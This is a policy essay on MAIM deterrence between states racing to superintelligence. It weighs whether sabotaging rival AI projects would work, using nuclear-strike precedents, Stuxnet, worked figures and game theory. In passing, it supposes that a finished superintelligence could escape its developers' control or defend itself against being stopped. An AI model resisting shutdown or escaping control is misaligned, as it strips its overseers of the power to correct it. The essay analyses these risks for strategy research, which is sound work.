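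Doubts about whether an attack would work help explain this restraint. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) collects declassified documents from the debate. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons facilities, and found no guarantee that any would succeed. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme and that China could rebuild what it lost. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but were interested in acting with the Soviet Union.

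American officials also knew too little about the programme to plan a bombing. In April 1962 the CIA had not yet worked out that a plant at Lanzhou was for enriching uranium. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and were surprised that it used uranium. An attack on the sites they thought most important could have left the source of that uranium untouched.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. Advocates of preventive attack have often credited the raid with keeping Iraq from getting nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid caused a substantial delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium.

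In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid on Osirak and secretly started one because of it. In a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor. The raid did force Iraqi scientists onto a harder and slower technical route, and their programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. If she is right, nobody can state the delay as a number of years, because the raid made it harder for Iraq to build a weapon but also gave it a reason to try.

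In 2007 Israel bombed al-Kibar, the site of a suspected Syrian reactor. *Seeking the Bomb*, a study of how states pursue nuclear weapons, describes the Syrian programme as "ultimately thwarted". Of these cases, Syria most strongly supports the idea that a single attack can end a programme.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, reviewed attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and cases in which governments seriously considered attacking but decided not to. They found that some attacks reduced the target's ability to build a bomb. The two Israeli raids, on Iraq and Syria, worked because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. Iraq had also depended on France, which refused to help its nuclear programme after the raid. In the Gulf War, the United States and its allies had limited success against Iraqi nuclear plants because they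 did not know which plants existed or where they were.

This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's account, since an attack can make a bomb both harder to build and more desirable. Past attacks may also make bombing look more effective than it generally is, because a government is more likely to bomb a programme that it thinks it can destroy. The attacks that took place probably did better than an attack on China would have.

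Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that the outcome of an attack on a nuclear programme depends on how far the programme has advanced. A government that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and it may struggle to find another supplier. A government that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild faster. It has also already spent a great deal, and some of its officials have a stake in continuing, so an attack may make it more determined. She expects mixed results for governments in between, and warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security.

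### Stuxnet and the 11 percent figure

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for covertly sabotaging a training run. MIRI draws the opposite lesson, saying the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

MIRI cites no source for this figure, but it probably comes from two numbers in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes, worked from international inspectors' reports. They found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The number of installed centrifuges had peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, and 1,000 is 11.5 percent of that.

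The calculation counts every centrifuge at the plant as a possible target, which may be wrong. The visible damage was in one section that held 2,952 centrifuges. If the worm reached only that section and all the losses occurred there, it destroyed about a third of its possible targets. But officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges could break in an ordinary year, so some of the 1,000 may have failed for other reasons. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the damage but could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm was built to attack.

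An attack that destroys only a low percentage of its targets may still have succeeded, because a saboteur who wants to stay hidden has to accept less damage. Albright and colleagues say that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without being noticed.

Even so, Iran's production rate for low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level for months, although it remained far below what the centrifuges should have achieved. A later report by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that the worm slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not stop it, or even delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

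The later report also gave a reason to take the losses more seriously. Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had installed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 to routine breakage, so without the worm it would have had enough left for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 to the worm would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve, even though 1,000 was only about a ninth of the number installed.

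Iran seems to have responded to Stuxnet by improving its defences. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and may have encouraged Iran to tighten security. She also showed that Iran had more centrifuges after the worm's discovery than before. The increase does not prove that the attack made Iran try harder, because Iran was already expanding the plant.

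The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyber weapons are harder to build, and easier to defend against, than people generally think. He believes these weapons can slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. This offers only limited support for MAIM, because MAIM needs sabotage to work between the United States and China, which are both strong states.

### Iran since Stuxnet

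Natanz was still operating eleven years later. The Intercept (2021) reports that Iranian technicians started a small batch of more efficient IR-6 centrifuges the day before another act of sabotage hit the plant in April 2021. The 2015 nuclear agreement had limited Iran to the older IR-1. Observers widely saw the new machines as a way to gain leverage in talks about reviving that agreement, so Iran's progress by then reflected diplomacy as well as its reaction to sabotage.

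In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Fordow, an underground enrichment plant that Iran had kept secret until 2009. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Reuters (2025) wrote on the day of the strikes that they would test the widely held view that such attacks can delay a programme but cannot end a determined push for a bomb.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps gave reasons to expect that an attack would only delay Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had spread the programme over several sites, perhaps including some that nobody outside knew about. It depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and its own engineers could rebuild fairly quickly. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack unlikely, partly because Iran had no history of direct war with Israel or the United States. They were wrong about that, but their doubts about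 what bombing could achieve did not depend on it.

Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, writing before the 2025 strikes, expected Iran to rebuild after an attack. He thought it might hide small facilities in residential areas or industrial parks, or more probably bury them where it believed neither Israel nor the United States could reach them. Further covert action and strikes might then be needed for months or years. Braut-Hegghammer also doubts that repeated attacks offer a lasting solution, and thinks a government in Iran's position would carry on unless it also received incentives to stop.

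The length of the delay after a site is destroyed therefore depends on how much equipment and material the country kept elsewhere, and on whether the people who know how to use them are still able and willing to work.

### Comparing AI projects with nuclear programmes

American and Chinese AI projects resemble Iran's nuclear programme more than Syria's on most of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified, but the United States and China still depend on a small number of chip suppliers.

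| | Syria in 2007 | Iran, as Fuhrmann and Kreps saw it in 2012 | American and Chinese AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One | Several, some perhaps secret | Many; the largest are visible to satellites |
| Reliance on foreign suppliers | High | Fairly low | High for the most advanced chips |
| Skill to rebuild | Limited | Considerable | Very high |
| Can the product be copied? | No | No | Yes, once a model exists |

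The difference in the last row is one of kind, not degree. If bombers destroy a store of enriched uranium, the owner has to enrich more. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and its owner can keep copies in several places. An attack on a data centre may therefore stop a model from being trained there, but it cannot remove a trained model once copies exist elsewhere.

### Why AI projects look easy to disable

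Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A state could build underground instead, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long.

An underground AI project would probably cost several hundred billion dollars in total, with some of the money coming out of the budget for chips. Engineers would have to cool an enormous computer underground, and would struggle to enlarge the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Once it opened, they could still recruit its staff or hack its computers.

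This is a good argument against starting to build underground in the middle of a race. It applies less to a state that began years earlier, or that buried only a small reserve site from which it could resume work after an attack. But Fordow shows that putting a site underground does not guarantee that a rival will not attack it.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Trying to remove a project's vulnerability to such disruption would also slow it, even if no attack came.

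In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending the paper claimed that states could severely disrupt every current large-scale AI project, because these projects need vast computing power in one place. The reader accepted that this need might not last, but suggested that states that valued mutual vulnerability might then agree to keep their computing power centralised anyway. Under such an agreement, a government would have to give up the easiest way to protect its project, which is to spread out its computing power.

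### Restarting a training run

Critics reply that developers can recover from most attacks. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and closely track its performance. MIRI therefore expects a developer to notice interference long before the run is finished, and to restart from the last good copy. The developer would lose the work done since that copy and the time spent finding the fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a run needs 100 days of undisturbed work. The developer takes 5 days to notice each act of sabotage, loses the work of those days, and spends another 5 days on repairs. Each attack therefore delays the run by 10 days, so a single attack lengthens it to 110 days. If the saboteur succeeds every 20 days, the developer keeps only 10 days of progress from each 20, and the run takes about 200 days. To keep the run from ever finishing, the saboteur must succeed at least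 every 10 days.

In this example, sabotage amounts to denial only when the attacker can do damage as fast as the developer can repair it. That pace would be hard to keep up, because the developer can learn of a weakness and fix it each time it discovers an attack, as Barzashka thinks happened in Iran.

A saboteur would do better with damage that goes unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. If the developer in the example discovered the damage only on the last day, it could lose all 100 days and might not know which of its saved copies to trust. MIRI accepts that developers may not notice damage immediately. But the developer would probably check a second run more closely, so even a very successful attack of this kind might work only once or twice.

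Destroyed equipment takes longer to repair or replace, but an attack has to destroy enough of it to stop a project. MIRI doubts that a cyberattack could do this, because a project may use different kinds of hardware at sites run by different organisations, and operators who spotted the attack could switch off the power before it spread. MIRI has similar doubts about missiles and drones, which would have to hit many sites.

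Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another one. They also expect developers to get better at dividing a training run among several places. A state that lost its largest data centre would still know how to build the next model, because the people who wrote the algorithms would remember them and have them in documents. By the time the state had replaced the lost chips, it might have found a way to build the model with fewer.

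### What the 2026 figures suggest

As of 2026, Epoch AI had located about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at large sites. An attacker who destroyed all of those sites would leave about 17 million chips elsewhere. A hidden training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need roughly half a percent of the world total.

These figures overstate what a single government could fall back on, since the chips belong to many companies in many countries. Some of the 17 million must also be in large sites that Epoch had not yet found but an intelligence agency could find. Still, each of the leading countries has plenty of places to continue its work. Researchers had listed 207 AI data centres in China by June 2025, and a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence could take over computers that serve ordinary customers.

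Smaller projects are even easier to move. DeepSeek trained V3 on about one ten-thousandth as many chips as the world had in 2026. A state seeking dominance would want far more chips than that, because its rivals would be using large sites too. An attack on its largest sites could therefore make it lose the lead without ending its work.

A recursion might also be easier to spread out than a large training run, whose chips work best close together because they constantly exchange results. Many of the artificial researchers could work in separate buildings, as human researchers do. But they would still need many chips to run experiments and train their successors, so an attack on the biggest sites would slow them down.

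On these figures, the critics' argument about attacks on buildings is the stronger one. Whether it keeps getting stronger depends on how the industry grows. If companies put most of their new chips into a few enormous sites, each site will become a more valuable target, but each will matter less if the total number of chips grows faster than the largest sites do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the need for huge data centres to end eventually, which would favour the critics however companies arrange their sites in the meantime.

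Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger argument about the chip supply. No amount of skill in AI research would let a country replace TSMC's chip factories quickly. The estimate of Iran's spare materials is relevant because losing equipment matters most when its owner cannot get more. If a state lost many of its chips and its suppliers could not or would not replace them, the delay would be much longer than from either problem alone.

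But interrupting the supply of chips would not affect the millions already in use, and a project close to a recursion might need no more. Some states would also find it hard to limit the interruption to a rival. The United States can restrict exports to China while its own companies keep buying, but China could cut off American companies only by disrupting production that much of the world relies on, which would go far beyond sabotaging a single AI project.

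### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, provide further evidence. MIRI's essay reports that in two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides' projects but did not stop them. The essay adds that its author had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development.

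The author calls this a "limited sample", and the results also depend on how the games were designed, because players can achieve only what the rules or the referee allow. If the designers assume that a developer recovers from a cyberattack within weeks, sabotage will cause delays in every session, however many people play. The exercises are better evidence of what players choose to do, and many players evidently saw sabotage as an ordinary part of competition.

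Slowing both countries would also do little for the one that is behind. Suppose China is six months of work behind the United States and sabotage cuts both to half their usual speed. China would then need a year to reach the point where the United States is now, but the United States would also do six months' worth of work in that year, so China would remain just as far behind.

### How much delay is enough

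A saboteur that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to keep delaying it indefinitely. But Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only until states arrange something better, so repeated delays could meet their aim even if no single attack ended a project.

A saboteur that wanted only to prevent a monopoly would need to do even less. If China were six months behind and could stop all American progress for six months without losing any of its own, it would catch up.

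Once a recursion begins, the delay needed for a rival to catch up grows quickly. In the earlier example, a leader that starts six months ahead and works at ten times the ordinary pace is two years ahead after two months. A rival working at the ordinary pace would then have to stop the leader completely for two years to catch up. If the attack destroyed data centres but left copies of the artificial researchers, the leader could resume its faster pace once it had enough chips to run them. An attack would therefore have to come early, when the evidence for it would be weakest.

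A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. The reader who defended the paper argued that theft counts as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would work best once the model is finished, when ordinary sabotage achieves least. But the leader's project would continue, and two governments would then each have a system they might lose control of.

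## Whether the threat is credible and outweighs the prize

Consider a government that is thinking about a bid for dominance and knows that a rival may sabotage it. Let q be the chance that the project survives, V the value of succeeding, c the loss of the programme if sabotage works, and P any further punishment that the rival adds, such as an attack on targets outside AI. If holding back costs nothing, racing pays on average when:

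qV > (1 − q)(c + P)

In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 and the programme costs 5. Without punishment, a state gains on average by racing if its project has more than about a 5 percent chance of surviving, so sabotage must work more than about 95 percent of the time to deter the state. A punishment of 50 raises that 5 percent threshold to about 35 percent, so sabotage needs to work only about two times in three.

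Sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. A delay still reduces the prize if it lets others catch up, because a government that finishes alongside its rivals wins no monopoly. If the expected delay cut the value of finishing from 100 to 20, the threshold without punishment would rise from 5 to 20 percent. But MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a government that believed it could dominate the world.

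Governments may also weigh losses more heavily than an expected-value calculation does. MIRI counts this in MAIM's favour, since cautious leaders who expect to lose a huge investment may hold back even if the average outcome favours the gamble. If governments gave losses double weight, the two thresholds would rise to about 9 and 52 percent. Fear of a rival could instead lead them to take risks they would normally refuse.

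### The cost of holding back

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state which halts its own project incurs "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival sabotages, because it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

If restraint also costs c, losing the programme is no longer a reason to hold back, and racing pays when:

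q(V + c) > (1 − q)P

Without punishment, the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of survival favours racing. The table shows how much punishment would make racing a bad choice, with the prize still worth 100 and the programme 5.

| Chance that the project survives | Punishment needed if restraint is free | Punishment needed if restraint costs the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Less than 1 | 6 |
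| 20% | 20 | 26 |
| 50% | 95 | 105 |
| 80% | 395 | 420 |

The objection probably overstates how much states would lose by holding back. Under MAIM, states would give up intelligence recursion and other bids for dominance, but they could keep their data centres and sell ordinary AI. A state that held back would therefore lose less than one whose data centres a rival had destroyed.

But the two columns differ little once the project has a fair chance of surviving. At even odds, the punishment has to be about as large as the prize, even if a state loses nothing by holding back. MAIM's main difficulty is that the programme is worth so little compared with the prize, and that remains true even if Rehman and his colleagues are wrong about what a state loses by halting.

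A government that held back could also lose much more than a programme if its rival then built superintelligence. If it valued that outcome at minus 100, it would do better to race even if it were certain to lose its programme and suffer a punishment of 50, because its total loss would be only 55. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to AGI, finds a similar "suicide region", in which states deploy early because the winner takes everything, even though they expect to end up worse off. In that model, an agreement to share enough of the prize removes the problem. Under MAIM, a government can hold back safely only if it trusts its own ability to sabotage the rival.

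### From denial to punishment

A threat only to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. It works because the sabotage would reduce the project's chance of survival and destroy what the state building it has invested. That investment is limited, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting power over every rival. Unless sabotage is almost certain to work, a state that wants to deter such a project has to threaten something else that the other state values.

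MIRI reaches the same conclusion and thinks an effective threat would have to include attacks on other assets or general hostilities. That would move MAIM away from the kind of deterrence that strategists usually consider more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

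The model also assumes that a successful racer escapes punishment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. If the rival could still inflict a punishment of 50 on the winner, racing would be worthwhile only with a chance of survival above 52 percent. But a winner that could still be punished would not have the dominance that made the prize worth 100.

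### Whether the rival would carry out the threat

A project's chance of survival depends on the rival's willingness to attack as well as its weapons. If a government thinks its rival is only 50% likely to attack, it can give its project at least a 50% chance of surviving, even if any attack would succeed.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM accurately describes events.

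Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance of effective sabotage, so an American project would have a 58 percent chance of surviving even if a six-month delay counted as complete failure. With the prize valued at 100 and the programme at 5, deterring the project would take a punishment of about 133. Delaney still thinks the United States would probably back down after an attack, because its public cares more about avoiding a world war than about dominance. If so, 100 overstates the prize, at least relative to the harm of a war. His estimates are personal judgements, but they show how quickly doubts about a rival's resolve weaken the threat.

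A state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney report that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by citing similar American warnings, but these warnings also count against MAIM. If they deter cyberattacks on American infrastructure, they may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

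Whether a threat to retaliate is credible depends largely on the kind of attack. A threat of nuclear retaliation for a corrupted training run would be hard to believe, since nobody would have died and the victim might not know who was responsible. Karl Mueller similarly finds that threats to retaliate for limited or deniable attacks on AI projects are hard to make credible, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attack that blacked out a region to stop a data centre would be much more likely to bring a severe response.

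The threats a rival would most readily carry out are the ones that do the least damage. Hackers already attack foreign networks routinely, but a developer can often recover from such an attack. Missiles would destroy more, but a government would hesitate to use them. Mazarr says the basic threat in MAIM "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a campaign of physical attacks, but weaker against cyberattacks or strikes on a few power stations.

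Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI project has a 30 percent chance of leading to the government's subjugation, which it counts as a loss of 100, and that an attack on the project would cut that chance to 15 percent. The attack would reduce its expected loss by 15. If it counts a major war as a loss of 1,000, a 1.5 percent chance of starting one would cancel that benefit. To justify attacking, a government would have to be very confident that it could control escalation, or value its independence very highly.

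Delaney thinks China might well value it that highly. Most governments make protecting their sovereignty their first priority, and the United States has sometimes tried to change regimes that challenged its interests. An American promise not to do this would be hard to believe, because a dominant United States would no longer face the international pressure that might make it keep its promise. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a sincere threat for a bluff. Delaney replies that China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating.

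### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

If superintelligence would not bring dominance, the racing state has less to gain, but its rival also has less reason to risk an attack.

The argument that AI could give one state dominance rests mainly on the speed of technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A state that kept such progress to itself might soon have weapons its rivals could not match.

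A state would still have to turn faster research into working weapons. Rendall and colleagues discuss sceptics who point out that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance would give a state an absolute advantage.

The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once, without being able to test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous economic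 and conventional military advantages could not safely invade such a rival.

Partial success would not be enough for the attacker. If a state had 600 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of them, 30 would remain. That is far below the 400 that McNamara considered enough to deter the Soviet Union, but few leaders would accept the loss of 30 cities in order to win. Fearon's argument is persuasive against the claim that superintelligence would make nuclear weapons useless, but it is less reassuring about other kinds of dominance. A state could lose its economic independence or control of its computer networks without being invaded, and its leaders might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over either.

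AI capabilities could also spread too quickly for one state to monopolise them. An article in Lawfare argues that a temporary lead would bring only small rewards, because weapons soon spread to other countries with the means to build them even before the digital era, and digital technology is easier to copy. China could also steal American models, but Delaney points out that it has fewer AI chips, so it might fall behind even with the same models. A stolen model would be worth less if the United States could run ten times as many copies of it.

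*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, a state that lost control of it would also be in mortal danger. Suppose a state values success at 100 and loss of control at minus 400. If a finished project has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, the average value of finishing is zero, and a rational government would hold back even without a threat of sabotage. A government that thought the risk was only 2 percent would still value finishing at 90.

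Leaders will have to decide before anyone knows the truth, so their beliefs matter more. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

Deterrence would be weakest if the racing state believed that superintelligence would bring dominance and its rival did not. The racing state would see a huge prize, while its rival would see little reason to risk a war over it. Delaney gives some reason to expect this combination, reporting that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China might understand the American project too late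 to threaten it.

### Escalating pressure and changing norms

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to divert resources to protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give rivals better grounds for stronger measures.

Protection costs money, but it also improves a project's chance of surviving. Suppose a project has a 4 percent chance of surviving, the prize is worth 100, and the state loses the 5 it spent on the programme if the project fails. Racing then loses 0.8 on average. If the threat of sabotage leads the state to spend 10 on protection, and this raises the chance to 20 percent, racing gains 6 on average, so the threat has made racing worthwhile.

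Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is stronger if protection slows a state down. A state six months ahead that spends a year moving its chips underground may lose its lead, and with it most of the prize. Pressure would therefore work best against a state with a small lead, and much less well once a recursion had put it years ahead.

Their claim about intentions is weaker. A state that hardens its data centres may be preparing a bid for dominance, or it may only fear attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. A Chinese analyst who saw only the hardening could easily mistake it for preparation for a bid for dominance. A state that openly continued a recursion after repeated warnings would reveal much more about its aims.

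Changes in norms could make the threat more credible. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, as it did with MAD. Delaney adds that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

The nuclear comparison shows that norms can change, but they may change too slowly for MAIM. Governments accepted nuclear deterrence after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do, whereas MAIM requires them to accept the risk of war before anyone has seen a superintelligence. A smaller AI disaster might persuade them, though it could equally lead them to seek an agreement.

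### What governments have said

In 2025, MIRI asked why states were not visibly threatening each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. But export controls don't amount to a threat of sabotage, because they slow Chinese projects whether or not China makes a bid for dominance. They therefore give China's leaders no particular reason to avoid one.

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that the United States "must make clear" how it regards rivals' destabilising AI projects. As Wildeford and Delaney describe it, the 2018 nuclear review dealt with attacks on the United States, not with AI that other countries build, so it did not make this clear.

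American leaders have talked more about winning. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, President Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this remark, also judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

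Mazarr likewise found that neither government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese views suggested that Chinese experts did not think their country was approaching a decisive disadvantage. They thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and that freely available models would help China win influence abroad.

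Russia could have a stronger motive than China to make such a threat. Delaney points out that Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI, whereas China can hope to catch up. But he is reasoning from Russia's interests and does not cite a Russian warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja, MIRI, and Mazarr cite no American, Chinese or Russian statement that threatens to sabotage a foreign AI project. This is weak evidence that no government had made such a threat by December 2026, because their essays date from 2025 and early 2026, none of them surveys official statements, and a government could have delivered a warning in private.

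Governments have good reasons to stay silent. If Washington declared that a dangerous AI project was a legitimate target, it would invite other governments to apply the same rule to American companies, which have more to lose. Beijing could make the threat with less hypocrisy, but would risk provoking the United States while still expecting to catch up by ordinary means.

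## How the threat can reward striking first

A threat of sabotage does little harm unless governments believe it. If they do, it may give them reasons to attack early, and MAIM would then add to the structural risk it is meant to reduce. Mazarr quotes an earlier warning by himself, Rehman and Mueller that rivals would watch each other with an intensity close to paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". How serious this danger is depends partly on whether a government would attack preventively, to stop a rival from becoming too strong, or pre-emptively, to strike before an attack it expects.

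### Promises that a dominant state could break

War harms both sides, so two governments that can foresee its outcome should prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to war, but one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it and no higher authority can stop it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) focuses on this problem and stresses large, rapid shifts in power.

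Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for all of them, and a war would cost each side 10, so fighting today is worth 40 to each. One of them, the leader, will soon have a superintelligence that raises its chance of winning to 95 percent. The leader could promise its rival 45 permanently and keep 55, which both would prefer to war today. But once it has the superintelligence, a war is worth 85 to the leader, so it will no longer accept 55. It would then have reason to leave the rival at most 15, so the rival fights now, while fighting is still worth 40.

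The rival has a reason to strike first because its chance of winning would fall by 45 points if it waited, while the two sides together would lose only 20 by fighting. If superintelligence raised the leader's chance only to 65 percent, a later war would be worth 55 to the leader, the same as keeping its promise, and the rival could safely wait. The leader could also compensate its rival in advance, but it would have little time to do so if superintelligence were close. Fearon observed that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it.

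Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same problem when they say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises. MAIM offers a partial way around it. If the leader leaves its project exposed, the rival doesn't have to trust the leader's promise, because it can still disable the project if the leader seems about to break that promise. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that a state can reassure others by remaining vulnerable to punishment for its later actions, provided they believe they will be able to punish it severely enough. With superintelligence, that condition may hold only for a while. A finished system might be able to defend itself, so the rival would lose its means of stopping the leader at about the time it most needed them. The rival's motive to attack would therefore be strongest shortly before the system was finished.

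Sabotage that does little harm to the state carrying it out also makes prevention more tempting. Suppose the rival in the example could preserve the present balance by hacking the project, losing 2 instead of the 10 it would lose in a war. It would keep 48 of its 50, and would do better to act whenever the expected shift in power was larger than 12 points, compared with 20 for war. The precise cyberweapons that Hendrycks recommends would therefore give governments a reason to act against smaller shifts, which are likely to be much more common.

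Scholars disagree about how large a shift superintelligence would bring. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme, despite having vastly more wealth and weapons. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

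In the numerical example, if the rival's nuclear weapons raised the leader's cost of war from 10 to 60, war would be worth only 35 to the leader even with superintelligence, so the leader would have good reason to keep its promise of 45. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, add that the major powers will probably reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time, and that a leader would be unsure how long its lead would last. If Vaynman, Volpe and Fearon are right, the commitment problem is much milder than the case for MAIM suggests.

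*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

### The fear of being hit first

A government that prefers peace to any attack may still attack if it is afraid enough that its rival will. A two-player game shows how. Each player can wait or strike, and the first number in each cell is the government's result and the second is its rival's.

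| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Government strikes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments do best if neither strikes. A government that is certain its rival will wait also waits, because waiting gets it 4 and striking gets it 3. If it is certain its rival will strike, it strikes, because that gets it 1 instead of 0. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and striking is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Waiting is therefore at least as good as striking when p is one half or more.

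That threshold depends heavily on what happens to a state that waits and is attacked. If the victim gets −4 instead of 0, a government should wait only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will wait too. If the victim gets 1, the same as when both strike, waiting is never worse than striking, however suspicious the government is. A second-strike capability has this effect because the victim can still do everything it could have done by striking at the same time as its rival.

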